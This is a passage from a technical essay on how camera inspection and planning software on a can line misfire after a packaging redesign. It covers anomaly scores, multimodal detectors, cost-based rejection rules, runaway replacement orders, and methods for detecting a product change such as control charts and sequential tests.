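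5. The software scores the remaining cans against the H1 bank, and those above the threshold leave as damaged.

In the earlier example with the green stripe, the H1 bank holds the vector for green, (6, 8), in place of the one for red, (6, 0). With this bank, a good holiday can scores 0.8 instead of 6 and passes. A torn holiday can scores 5 and fails, so the stripe no longer hides the tear. An old can with a red stripe scores about 6 and also fails, which is correct during a holiday order.

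The check depends on the order data. Suppose the holiday cans reach the camera at 14:00 but the record changes only at 14:10. For ten minutes the system compares holiday cans with the old artwork and rejects all 12,000 of them, worth $2,400. If the record changes too early, the last ordinary cans on the conveyor fail instead. Switching the record at a physical gap between the two runs, rather than at a set time, prevents some of these false rejections. Wrong data can do more harm than late data, as the table shows.

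| What the company wants | Order record | Cans on the line | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | Holiday | Holiday | Pass | Correct |
| Holiday | Holiday | Ordinary | Reject | Correct |
| Holiday | Ordinary | Holiday | Reject | False reject |
| Holiday | Ordinary | Ordinary | Pass | Escape |
| Ordinary | Holiday | Holiday | Pass | Escape |

In both escapes, the cans match the record, but the record is wrong. This can easily happen if the warehouse uses the same faulty record to pick the cans, and the inspection system then gives no warning. When the cans and the record don't match, the system raises an alarm but can't tell which is wrong. A long run of identical mismatches may come from an outdated record or from a delivery like High Noon's, and someone has to find out which.

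### Multimodal models with a reference picture

Much recent research gives the reference or the rule to a *multimodal model*, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. This is appealing because an engineer could describe a new design in a sentence, or supply one picture of it, without training a new detector.

In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models be Guided to Improve Industrial Anomaly Detection?* (2025), the model receives a picture of a normal hazelnut, a picture of the nut being inspected and a written list of possible defects, such as holes, cracks and cuts. The instructions tell it to note the colour, texture and shape of the normal nut, compare them with the second picture, and choose an answer from a list. *MMR-AD* (2026) uses a shorter prompt, which states that the first picture is a normal sample and asks for any defects in the second.

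*AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of what the reference picture contributes. General models process each picture separately and compare them only later, in the part that handles language, so they tend to detect a hole but miss a faint scratch. AD-Copilot adds a component that compares the two pictures directly and condenses the differences into 100 tokens, the units of input a language model processes. The team trained it on more than 620,000 examples from 327 kinds of industrial product, each pairing a picture with one of a normal unit. They tested it on MMAD, a set of multiple-choice questions about products that were not in the training data.

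AD-Copilot's F1 score was 74.23% with a reference picture and 36.41% without one. Written background knowledge about the products added much less, raising F1 to 74.59% when supplied only at inspection and to 77.60% when the model had also trained with it.

Even with the reference, AD-Copilot correctly judged whether a unit was defective only 73.95% of the time, compared with 86.90% for ordinary people and 95.24% for experts. Its average over all seven kinds of question is higher, at 82.29%, because it includes easier tasks such as naming the object. With a 26% error rate, an inspector would misjudge about 310 units a minute on the illustrative line, though the benchmark's mix of good and bad units differs greatly from a factory's.

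The order has to determine which reference picture the system uses, even where another picture would match the unit better. Jiang and colleagues raised their average from 82.29% to 83.37% by choosing the normal picture most similar to the unit under test, and *MMR-AD* also pairs each unit with its nearest match. On a line with two designs, this would bring back the original problem, because the system would compare a holiday can on an ordinary order with the holiday reference and pass it.

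### Written rules

Samele and colleagues tested whether a written instruction changes the verdict of three specialised detectors that accept text, with poor results. AnomalyGPT, which combines a detector with a language model, scored an AUROC of 97.4% on MVTec AD. Its score stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt or deleted either the list of defects or the description of a normal unit. It fell to 82.6% only when they also removed the object's name.

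Their second test is most like the holiday can case, because the correct verdict depends on the instruction. The prompt tells the detector to inspect one part of a product, such as the grey wire in a cable. The researchers first used only flawless products as the good examples, then added products with defects in other parts, which the detector should ignore.

| Detector | AUROC, good units all flawless (%) | AUROC, good units include defects elsewhere (%) |
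|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 90.3 | 66.3 |
| LogSAD | 97.6 | 73.0 |
| LogSAD with a mask | 73.6 | 65.1 |
| AA-CLIP | 79.1 | 64.7 |

The detectors still reacted to defects they were instructed to ignore. The mask blanks out everything except the named part, and Samele and colleagues conclude that it partly restores the detectors' ability to follow the instruction, because scores drop less with it. But LogSAD scored lower with the mask than without it, partly because the mask sometimes hides the defect. On the electrical panels, prompts that named the component and the type of error gave AUROCs of 71.2% for AnomalyGPT, 50.5% for LogSAD and 31.5% for AA-CLIP. None of the three did better than with a general prompt.

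General-purpose models follow written rules better. Jian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them in *FORGE*, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus, on industrial parts such as screws, nuts and connectors. In one test, five of the models received a list of the parts an assembly should contain, with the number and function of each, and had to identify what was missing from a photograph. The best four answered 74.9% to 90.7% of the 240 cases correctly, compared with 23.3% expected from guessing.

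The complete assemblies in that test matter most to a factory, because nearly every unit on a real line is good. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 98.3% of them as complete and GPT-5.2 recognised 80.0%. Seed 1.6, a model from ByteDance, recognised only 43.3% and reported a missing part in most of the rest. At GPT-5.2's rate, the example line would reject about 240 good cans a minute.

Reference pictures helped these models less reliably than they helped AD-Copilot. When the models had to find the part that didn't belong in a batch, pictures of correct batches raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 72.2% to 76.3% but lowered Claude 4.5 Opus's from 59.4% to 56.2%. Adding solved examples raised their scores to 82.3% and 61.0%. Jian and colleagues conclude that the models can find and match the parts but lack knowledge of manufacturing. Several of these models now have newer versions, which may do better.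 The tests show how well a model can apply a reference or a rule, but none used redesigned packaging, so they don't show how well it would handle a new label.

Speed is another obstacle. At 20 cans a second, a system that inspects one can at a time has 50 milliseconds for each. *SAEC* (2025) names the models' size, computing needs and memory use as the main barriers to using them in factories, and proposes dividing the work between computers at the line and in the cloud according to each inspection's complexity. Jiang and colleagues report that training AD-Copilot, which has 7 billion parameters, took about 2,400 hours of processor time, but they do not report how long each inspection takes. A plant could use a slow model only at the changeover, to compare the first few cans with the approved artwork, and a fast detector for the rest of the run. That would catch a wrong delivery at the start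 of an order, but not a pallet of wrong cans that reached the line an hour later.

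## How a reject turns into an unnecessary corrective action

Finding out whether the cans or the order record is wrong takes minutes, but on the illustrative line a can passes the camera every 50 milliseconds, so the system has to act before anyone knows. A *corrective action* is whatever a plant does about a supposed error, such as ejecting a can, adjusting or stopping a machine, or making replacements. The usual default is to eject the can, which is sensible for an occasional doubtful one. After a redesign, ejection wastes good cans, and the waste could grow much larger if other software treats those cans as lost output and orders more.

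### When rejecting a doubtful can pays

Suppose a false reject costs $0.20, the value of the can, and an escape costs $50 in complaints, returns and staff time. (Both figures are invented.) Let p be the probability that a particular can is defective. Passing it costs 50p on average, and rejecting it costs 0.20(1 − p). Rejecting is cheaper when

50p > 0.20(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.20 / 50.20 ≈ 0.004.

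At these prices, stopping one bad can is worth throwing away up to 250 good ones, so the system should reject any can with more than about a 0.4% chance of being defective. A rejected can may well be 99% likely to be good.

This is a case of the general rule in Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which recommends the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less probable possibility. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, and criticises a standard loan dataset in which refusing a good borrower costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. By Elkan's reasoning, the plant should charge $0.20 for every ejected can, good or bad, because it loses the can in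 both cases. The condition then becomes 50p > 0.20, which raises the limit only from 0.398% to 0.4%.

On the illustrative line, an uninspected can has a 0.1% chance of being defective, so it should pass, but a can that the system has rejected has a 16.5% chance, far above the limit. Each hour, the 360 false rejects cost $72, while the 71 defective cans that the system stops would have cost $3,550. If the system still caught 99% of defects, it could falsely reject about a quarter of all good cans before rejection cost more than it saved.

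### One mistake shared by every can

The rule depends on the accuracy of p. In *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Bristol, Perello Nieto notes that optimal decisions require the true probabilities, though people use estimates in practice. Errors in the estimates do little harm if they are unrelated from one can to the next, as when one can has a patch of glare and another a drop of water. If the false rejects on the illustrative line are independent, they average 360 an hour, with a standard deviation of about 19. They then cost an average of $72 an hour, with a standard deviation of about $4.

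A redesign puts the same error into every estimate. Before the redesign, a defective can is 198 times as likely to fail inspection as a good one (99% against 0.5%), so a rejection is evidence of a defect. Afterwards, every can fails, the ratio falls to 1, and a rejected can's true p is only 0.1%. That is below the limit, so if the cans are in an approved new design, the rule would pass them if it used the correct p. The system still uses the old p and keeps rejecting them. In an hour it throws away 71,928 good cans, worth $14,386, to stop 72 defective ones that would have cost $3,600.

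Elkan proves a formula for correcting p when the share of defective units changes, for instance because a line starts to run badly. But the proof assumes that good and defective units each look as they did before. New artwork breaks that assumption, so the formula can't correct the estimate.

The plant can't pass everything with a new look either, because the wrong cans may have been delivered. Let q be the probability that all N cans in the new artwork are wrong. Passing them costs 50qN on average, and rejecting them costs 0.20(1 − q)N. These costs are equal when q is about 0.4%, the same limit as before, regardless of N. So if the plant can only pass or reject the whole run, it should reject it unless it is more than 99.6% sure that the artwork is approved.

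N still matters, even though this seems to support the per-can rule, because a larger N makes a wrong guess more costly and so makes it more valuable to find out the answer. Paying someone to examine one doubtful can makes little sense when throwing it away costs $0.20. In a run of new cans, one answer determines whether to pass or reject 72,000 cans an hour, worth $14,400. The per-can rule compares only passing and rejecting, so it leaves out the option of asking someone, even when asking would cost little compared with a wrong guess.

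### From rejected cans to replacement orders

Planning software may receive only a count of the cans that passed, not the pictures, and compare that count with the order. In that case, a good can that the camera rejected counts as one the plant failed to make.

Starbucks had a related problem with stock in its coffeehouses. Fortune (2026) reports that after nine months the company dropped an automated tool that tracked shortages of items such as milk and syrup. According to Maruccia's *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles*, the tool ran on tablets with cameras and laser sensors, and could miss a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting others on the same shelf. Staff went back to counting by hand. Neither report mentions over-ordering, but a system that reordered from those counts would have ordered syrup the store already had.

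Factories have long made extra units to cover expected rejects. If a planner wants D good units and expects the inspection system to reject a share r of them, the plant must make N units such that N(1 − r) = D, so

N = D / (1 − r).

For an order of 20,000 cans, this gives the following totals.

| Reject rate r | Cans to make | Extra cans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 20,121 | 121 |
| 5% | 21,053 | 1,053 |
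| 50% | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 95% | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| 99% | 2,000,000 | 1,980,000 |

The formula adds few extra cans at ordinary reject rates, but the number rises steeply as the rate approaches 100%. At 95%, an order that should take about 17 minutes occupies the line for five and a half hours. If the rejected cans were good, the 380,000 extra cans are surplus. At $0.20 each, they cost $76,000, compared with $4,000 for the order itself.

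The plant reaches the same total if the software never uses this formula and merely replaces whatever the camera rejects. The first run makes 20,000 cans, of which 19,000 fail. The second makes 19,000, of which 18,050 fail, and so on. The total is

S = D + Dr + Dr² + Dr³ + …

Multiplying the series by r removes its first term, so S − rS = D and S = D / (1 − r), which is again 400,000. Each order is smaller than the one before, so no single order looks alarming. After 14 runs the plant has made about 205,000 cans and is still more than 9,700 short. If the camera rejected every can, as in the earlier example of new artwork, each replacement run would be as large as the first and the series would never end.

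Updating the inspection system doesn't necessarily end the overproduction. Suppose the reject rate returns to 0.6%, but the planning software still uses last week's 95%. For the next order of 20,000 cans, it schedules 400,000. This time 397,600 pass, which is 377,600 more than the customer ordered.

### What the research on random yield assumes

Operations researchers have studied this calculation for decades, at first under the name "reject allowance". *Optimal Lot Sizes with Geometric Production Yield and Rigid Demand* cites a 1960 paper by R. E. Levitan, "The optimum reject allowance problem". By the time Yano and Lee reviewed the field in *Lot Sizing with Random Yields* (1995), it covered uncertain purchases as well as uncertain production, so it is also relevant to software that reorders from a supplier.

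Grosfeld-Nir and He (1997), in *Production Systems with Rigid Demands, Random Yields, and Inspections*, study a plant that must fill an order completely, however many runs it takes. Each run has a fixed set-up cost and a cost per unit. Inspectors check units one at a time until they have enough good ones or have checked the whole run, and the plant scraps any surplus. Larger runs mean paying for fewer set-ups but risk overproduction.

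They prove that if each unit passes independently with probability θ, the expected number of inspections is D/θ, whatever the size of the runs. Since θ is 1 − r, this is the total in the table. When each run is exactly as large as the remaining shortfall, the inspectors have to check every can, so D/θ is also the expected number of cans made. With θ at 5%, the plant makes 400,000 cans on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2,800, so the waste is almost certain.

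Grosfeld-Nir and He also consider "all-or-nothing" yields, where the units in a run are either all good or all bad. This is closer to a design change, in which one cause determines whether every can passes. If each run of 20,000 cans had a 5% chance of passing, the average total would still be 400,000 cans, but the total would vary widely. There would be about an 8% chance that the first 50 runs, a million cans, all failed. Grosfeld-Nir and He point out that inspecting a whole run is pointless in this case, because one unit shows whether the rest are good. For a redesign, a person could learn as much by comparing a single can with the approved artwork as by having the camera inspect 20,000.

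Even the all-or-nothing model overestimates the chance that a replacement run will pass. In the model, each run has a fresh chance of success, but a second run with the new artwork fails for the same reason as the first. The model also assumes that inspection results are correct, so θ describes how well the plant makes the product. After a redesign, the reject rate instead reflects how outdated the camera's standard is, and replacement runs do not update that standard.

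Grosfeld-Nir and He examine a third pattern, in which a machine works properly until it goes out of control and then makes only defective units. A pallet of wrong cans arriving halfway through an order would look like this, and so would a switch to new artwork, although those cans are good. The best run size differs greatly between these patterns, and they say that knowing which one applies can help even without an exact calculation. Planning software that stores a single reject rate can't distinguish the patterns.

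### The holiday-label story

In March 2026 the press carried a story about an unnamed drinks maker that overproduced after switching to holiday labels. Bowling (2026) credits the story to CNBC in *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See*, a post on an AI consultancy's blog. By this account, the company's AI system mistook the unfamiliar packaging for an error and ordered hundreds of thousands of extra cans. Second-hand accounts differ on the quantity and do not establish that a camera was involved. Bowling adds that the system treated the labels as defective products, but offers no evidence. The calculation above shows how such a surplus could arise, but it does not reconstruct what happened at that company.

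### Adjusting a machine that was working

Some plants also use inspection results to adjust their machines, such as by moving a label applicator when labels land off centre. These adjustments can make a good process worse even when the product hasn't been redesigned. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality management, showed why with a funnel and a marble. He credited the idea to Lloyd S. Nelson, a statistician at the Nashua Corporation.

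Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, and it comes to rest a little way off. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, sets out four ways to aim the next drop:

1. Leave the funnel where it is.
2. Move the funnel from its present position by the opposite of the last error.
3. Measure the same correction from the target instead of from the funnel's present position.
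4. Put the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Correcting from the funnel's present position seems the most reasonable, and it is what many people do on instinct. Olsen uses a toy dart gun in class, and if the first dart goes right, some students always tell the volunteer to aim left. Yet the correction doubles the variance. Let aₖ be the aim on drop k, measured from the target, and let eₖ be a random error with variance σ². The marble stops at yₖ = aₖ + eₖ. The next aim is

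aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − yₖ = −eₖ,

so the next marble stops at

yₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ.

Each drop now carries its own error and the reverse of the previous one. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Leaving the funnel alone would have kept the variance at σ².

Unnecessary corrections can greatly increase the number of rejects on a labelling machine. Suppose labels land around the right position with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the plant rejects any label more than 3 mm off. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% of labels fail. Correcting the machine after every label raises the standard deviation to 1.41 mm, and about 3.4% fail.

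The third and fourth methods are unstable, and the variance under each grows to kσ² by drop k. Olsen compares the fourth to an operator who matches each unit, for example in colour, to the one before instead of the original target. After 100 units, the standard deviation would be ten times σ.

Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, define this kind of over-adjustment as reacting to ordinary random variation as if it had a special cause. In their example, people arriving at a conference room at different times keep changing the thermostat, which makes the temperature swing more. The Deming Institute considers it the same mistake to adjust a process because one result fell outside its requirements.

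Macgregor (1990) objects in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that adjustment increases variance only in certain situations. He writes that these are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where automatic control has worked very well for decades. The objection is right when an error persists. If something has shifted the machine by a distance s, leaving it alone gives an average squared error of s² + σ², while correcting after each unit gives 2σ², so correction is better whenever s is larger than σ.

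A redesign can look just like a persistent shift, and correcting for it can create a real production error. Suppose the camera finds a label's position from its logo, and the new artwork has the logo 5 mm further to the right. Every label is correctly placed, but the camera measures each one as 5 mm too far right, so the controller moves the applicator 5 mm to the left. From the next label on, the logo sits on average where the old one did. The camera measures an average error of zero and accepts the labels, although they are now on average 5 mm too far left. A controller that waited for 50 labels to show the same error would still make this correction, only later.

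### The case for automatic rejection

Despite this waste, a plant should let the system eject products without a person's approval, at least where a defective product that reaches a customer could injure someone. 24/7 Wall St.'s *High Noon Admits Major Labeling Error, Plus Recalled Products with Catastrophic Impacts* (2025) describes a recall of Ritz peanut butter crackers in packets labelled as cheese crackers. The outer cartons were correct, but a buyer with a nut allergy who saw only the packet could have been misled. *Recall of popular soft drink hits 77,000 cans* (Miller, 2026) reports that a Utah company recalled over 77,000 cans of 7UP Tropical because some packages labelled zero-sugar contained the full-sugar drink. That error could matter to a customer with diabetes.

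The cost rule supports strictness in such cases. If an escape could cost $1 million, rejecting a can at $0.20 is worthwhile once the chance of that escape exceeds one in five million. The $1 million figure applies only to dangerous defects. If the plant also used it for scuffed labels, the rule would require rejecting the entire output. A person can't judge 20 cans a second, and periodic checks miss the cans in between. A camera might not have prevented either recall, but when the inspection system finds a mismatch with the order, it should remove the can at once.

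Protecting the customer is a reason to eject a suspect packet of crackers, but not to replace it automatically, because making another packet adds no protection. The plant can delay the replacement until someone has looked at the rejects, though the order will then be late.

### Actions with and without a limit

Ejecting and remaking also differ in how much a wrong verdict can cost. Ejection is a *bounded* action, meaning that what is already on the line limits the loss. Each ejection can waste at most one can. The illustrative line can lose at most 72,000 cans an hour, or $14,400, and less if the plant puts the ejected cans on *hold*, neither shipping nor scrapping them, and later releases the good ones. Stopping the line is bounded too, since the plant loses at most what the line would have produced while idle. A stop also gets people's attention, as the missing scoops did at Osthofen.

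Without some other limit, remaking and reordering can continue indefinitely, because the new cans pass the same camera and their rejection triggers the next order. For an order of D cans, ejection alone can waste at most D. If the camera rejects a fraction r of the cans, the replacement loop can waste D·r / (1 − r), which has no upper limit as r approaches 1. The loop eventually stops when the warehouse is full, the materials run out or a person notices. A reorder also commits money to a supplier, who may not return it.

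Machine adjustment can belong to either group. One wrong correction affects every later can, and repeated corrections may take the machine further from its target. A mechanical stop or a software limit of 1 mm would keep the applicator in the logo example from moving the full 5 mm.

A similar limit works for production orders. If the planning software needs a person's approval to add more than 5% to an order of 20,000 cans, an outdated camera standard can cause at most 1,000 unnecessary cans, worth $200, to be made without that approval, instead of 380,000. At the usual reject rate of 0.6%, the plant needs only 121 extra cans, so the limit would hardly ever interfere with a normal order. The limit does not get the good cans out of the reject bin, so the plant would still need an alarm on the reject rate to prompt someone to check them.

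## Detecting that the product has changed

An alarm on the reject rate can reveal a redesign because a redesign changes many cans at once. A single can gives much weaker evidence. Its anomaly score measures how unfamiliar it looks, as do most out-of-distribution scores. Adding one of those scores may therefore only confirm that the can is unusual, without showing whether it is damaged or redesigned.

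The two kinds of score are closely related. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) uses outlier detection methods to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and reports better results than the specialised techniques available at the time.

### Scores for a single can

For a classifier, the simplest score is its *softmax confidence*, the largest probability it gives to any category:

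s(x) = max over c of P(c | x).

Low confidence is a useful sign that a can lies near the border between two known categories, for example because its label has a crease so faint that the can could count as good or bad. It is a less reliable sign of a new design, because ambiguous cans of the old design also receive low confidence and a redesigned can may receive 98% confidence, as in the earlier example of the silver flash. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found both problems in classifiers trained on ImageNet. The classifiers were unsure about familiar photographs that showed several objects, and their confidence barely separated these from photographs of new categories, with an AUROC of about 60%. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar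 ones.

*Mahalanobis distance* works on the features instead of the final probabilities. It measures how far a can lies from the average good can, relative to how much good cans normally vary:

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ),

where e is the can's feature vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2 among good cans. A can that is off by 2 in the first feature is one standard deviation from the average, which is ordinary. A can that is off by 1 in the second is five standard deviations away, although by straight-line distance it would seem the more normal of the two.

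Mahalanobis distance helps only if the features capture the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Irrelevant features also make the distance less useful for detection. When the researchers kept only the features most useful for detecting one set of new images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one set made other sets harder to detect.

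A *nearest-neighbour* score, like the one in PatchCore, uses the distance to the closest stored examples and makes no assumption about the shape of the good group. This matters when a plant has more than one approved design. Suppose ordinary cans lie near 0 on some feature and holiday cans near 10, with little spread around each. Their joint average is 5, so a misprint at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and looks perfectly normal. A nearest-neighbour score would flag the misprint because the nearest stored can is far away. Fitting a separate average to each design would also solve the problem.

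None of these distances separates damage from redesign. In the earlier example, the torn can with the old artwork scored 5 and the good can with the new artwork scored 6. The number of affected patches helps a little. A tear might push 10 of a picture's 784 patches over the threshold, while a new label might push 400 over. But a new logo affects only a few patches and a crushed can affects many, so this count is at best a hint.

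Combining scores can still be useful for choosing images for retraining, where it matters little why an image looks unusual. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) use two filters for this purpose in inspection systems for printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles. The first discards images on which the classifier has low confidence. The second uses another model to compare the content and pixel values of the remaining images with those of the original training set, to catch images on which the classifier is confident but wrong. Fewer than 9% of the wrongly labelled images got past both filters.

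Li and colleagues argue that minor changes to the scores will not fix them. A more natural remedy is to train the classifier with an extra category for "anything else", but they found that this works only when the training examples resemble what later arrives. When they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", it put bottles and cans in the extra category but did badly on hamsters and mice. A plant that is planning a redesign can meet this condition by photographing the new cans before the launch, but it can't do that for a change it doesn't know about, such as one a supplier makes without notice.

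### Many cans changing together

Defects that arise independently differ from can to can. One can has a tear near the rim and the next has a smudge on the logo. A redesign moves every can's features in nearly the same direction, and a simple calculation can measure this. Let dᵢ be the difference between the feature vector of rejected can i and the average vector of good cans, and let uᵢ = dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖ be the same difference scaled to length 1. For n rejected cans,

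R = ‖u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ‖ / n.

If all the differences point the same way, R is 1. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and R is typically about 1/√n, or 0.33 for nine rejects. If six of the nine have the new design and the other three are unrelated defects, R is about √(6² + 3) / 9 = 0.69.

Real rejects are never perfectly scattered, because a recurring patch of glare affects many cans in the same way. The plant could therefore compute R for groups of nine past rejects and set its limit from those values rather than from the formula.

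Some redesigns are too slight to cause rejections, so R can't detect them, but the median anomaly score of all cans can reveal them. Suppose good cans usually score about 0.8 and a slightly altered label raises every score by 0.3. The cans still pass at a threshold of 1.5, but the median rises from 0.8 to 1.1. Scattered defects hardly affect the median. Even if 5% of the cans were defective and scored higher than all the good ones, the median would only move from the 50th to the 52.6th percentile of the good cans' scores.

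A systematic fault, such as the wrong roll of labels or a misaligned printing jig, produces the same pattern as a redesign, so the plant still needs the order record or a person to tell whether anyone approved the change.

### A control chart on the reject rate

The reject rate is easier to monitor than the features, because any inspection system that counts its rejects can supply it. A *control chart* plots such a figure over time and raises an alarm when it leaves the range expected in normal operation. For a normal reject rate p and windows of n cans, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

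limit = p + 3√[p(1 − p) / n].

On the illustrative line, p is 0.6%. A window of 500 cans lasts 25 seconds and normally contains three rejects. The limit is 0.006 + 3√(0.006 × 0.994 / 500) = 0.0164, or about 1.6%. That is 8.2 cans in 500, so nine rejects trigger the alarm.

If the camera rejects every can of a new design, the count passes the limit within nine cans, or less than half a second. Software that updates the count after each can would raise the alarm at that point. Software that checks only at the end of each window might take about 25 seconds, and by then the plant would have ejected about 500 good cans, worth $100.

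A mixture is harder to detect. Suppose 1% of the cans carry the new design, perhaps because someone has put a few of them on a pallet of old ones, and the camera rejects 95% of those. The overall reject rate becomes

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.006 = 0.0154.

A window then contains 7.7 rejects on average, just below the alarm level of nine. The chance of nine or more is about 37%, so the alarm takes nearly three windows on average, or 68 seconds.

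The three-sigma limit also gives more false alarms than a normal distribution would predict, because small reject counts have a longer upper tail. Under a normal distribution, a window would exceed the limit by chance 0.135% of the time, or about once every five hours. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of nine or more rejects when nothing has changed is 0.37%, so false alarms come roughly every two hours. Operators may soon learn to ignore such an alarm.

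The plant can instead choose its limit from the exact binomial probabilities. Ten rejects is the lowest limit that keeps the false-alarm chance below the intended 0.135% per window. The table shows the effect of this limit and stricter ones.

| Rejects that raise the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance per window of detecting the 1% mixture | Average time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
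| 9 | 1.9 hours | 37% | 1.1 minutes |
| 10 | 6.6 hours | 25% | 1.7 minutes |
| 11 | 25 hours | 16% | 2.7 minutes |
| 12 | 4.4 days | 9% | 4.6 minutes |

A limit of 12 seems better than a limit of nine. It delays detection of the mixture by about three and a half minutes, during which the camera rejects some 40 more good cans, worth $8 in total. But it cuts false alarms from about a dozen a day to fewer than two a week, and a full redesign still triggers the alarm almost immediately. Longer windows help too. With 5,000 cans, the three-sigma limit is 47 rejects and the mixture produces about 77, so detection is nearly certain but takes more than four minutes.

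These calculations assume that one reject doesn't make the next more likely. On a real line, a drop of water on the lens might cause twenty false rejects in a row, so the plant should check any limit against its own records.

The chart should also flag too few rejects. A classifier that passes every can in the new artwork would lower the reject rate to zero, but a window of 500 cans without a reject is weak evidence of this, since one window in 20 has none even in normal operation. A run of about 1,100 cans without a reject, or 55 seconds of production, would have a probability of only 0.135% in normal operation. The chart would miss a redesign that the camera classifies just as it did the old label, because the reject rate would not change.

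### Comparing two batches of images

A *two-sample test* estimates whether two batches could have come from the same source. It can compare recent pictures with reference pictures even when the reject rate hasn't changed. For a single number per can, such as the anomaly score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|,

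where F(z) is the share of cans in a batch with a value of at most z. If half of the reference cans score no more than 0.8, but only a fifth of the recent ones do, the gap at that point is 0.3. With 50 cans in each batch, a gap of about 0.27 would occur by chance one time in twenty. With 500 in each, a gap of only 0.09 would be that rare, so larger batches reveal smaller changes.

Images have many features, and testing each one separately makes a false alarm more likely. A common correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. With 32 features and a permitted rate of 5%, each test uses a threshold of about 0.16%. Other methods compare all the features together, or train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If that classifier does better than guessing on images it hasn't seen, the old and new images differ.

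Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches in *Failing Loudly*, mainly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They created the shifts themselves, for instance by rotating or enlarging the images, adding noise, or removing some images of one digit. The best method overall took the output probabilities of an ordinary trained classifier and tested each separately. The second classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer because it had too little data to learn from. The table shows how often the best method detected shifts affecting some or all of the images, averaged over the different kinds of shift.

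| Share of images affected | 10 images (%) | 50 images (%) | 100 images (%) | 1,000 images (%) | 10,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 24 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% | 14 | 52 | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% | 26 | 61 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

The averages include some very faint shifts. With 50 images, the method detected 78% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. New artwork probably counts as a large shift, though the study didn't include packaging. For shifts that affect only a tenth of the images, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection on individual images may work better. A 1% mixture of designs would be even harder to detect with a two-sample test.

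Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test then detects differences that don't matter. It flagged MNIST's training and test sets as different, although they are supposed to be random samples of the same digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which didn't affect the classifier's accuracy. On a factory line that takes 72,000 pictures an hour, a two-sample test might flag a lamp with slightly warmer light as readily as a new label.

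The second classifier is weak on small samples, but it can pick out the images it most confidently assigns to the new batch. A person can then look at a few typical examples instead of a p-value.

### Tests that run without a fixed sample size

The tests above need a batch size set in advance, but nobody knows how many cans it will take to detect a given change. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, point out that repeating such a test as more data arrive requires a correction, which makes the test less sensitive. Without the correction, a test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on every 500 cans, would raise about seven false alarms an hour on the illustrative line.

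A *sequential test* adds up evidence can by can, and the plant may check it at any time. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that something has changed. She starts with $1 and bets on the 1% mixture from the control-chart example, in which the reject rate rises from 0.6% to 1.544%. Each rejected can multiplies her money by 0.01544 / 0.006 = 2.573, and each can that passes multiplies it by 0.98456 / 0.994 = 0.9905. If the reject rate is still 0.6%, the average multiplier is

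0.006 × 2.573 + 0.994 × 0.9905 = 1,

so the game is fair and she can't expect to gain. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that she *ever* multiplies her money by c in a fair game is at most 1/c. If the alarm goes off when she reaches $100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

If 1% of the cans have the new design from the start of an order, she reaches $100 after roughly 1,000 cans, or 50 seconds. If every can has the new design and the camera rejects them all, she reaches $100 after five cans.

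A later change takes longer to detect, because the gambler loses money while she waits for it. After ten uneventful minutes she has almost nothing left, and the same 1% mixture would then take about eight minutes to detect. The plant could restart the test with each order. It could also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new gambler at every can and raises the alarm when their combined money reaches c. This procedure doesn't limit the probability of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees an average of at least c cans before one. If c is 1.73 million, that average is at least a day of production on the illustrative line.

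*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ranks instead of rejects. Each new observation receives a p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier observations that look at least as strange. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of very low ones increases the gambler's winnings, which is evidence of a change. The main test measures strangeness by the model's error, so it needs the correct answers, but a companion test uses only the inputs and their nearest neighbours.

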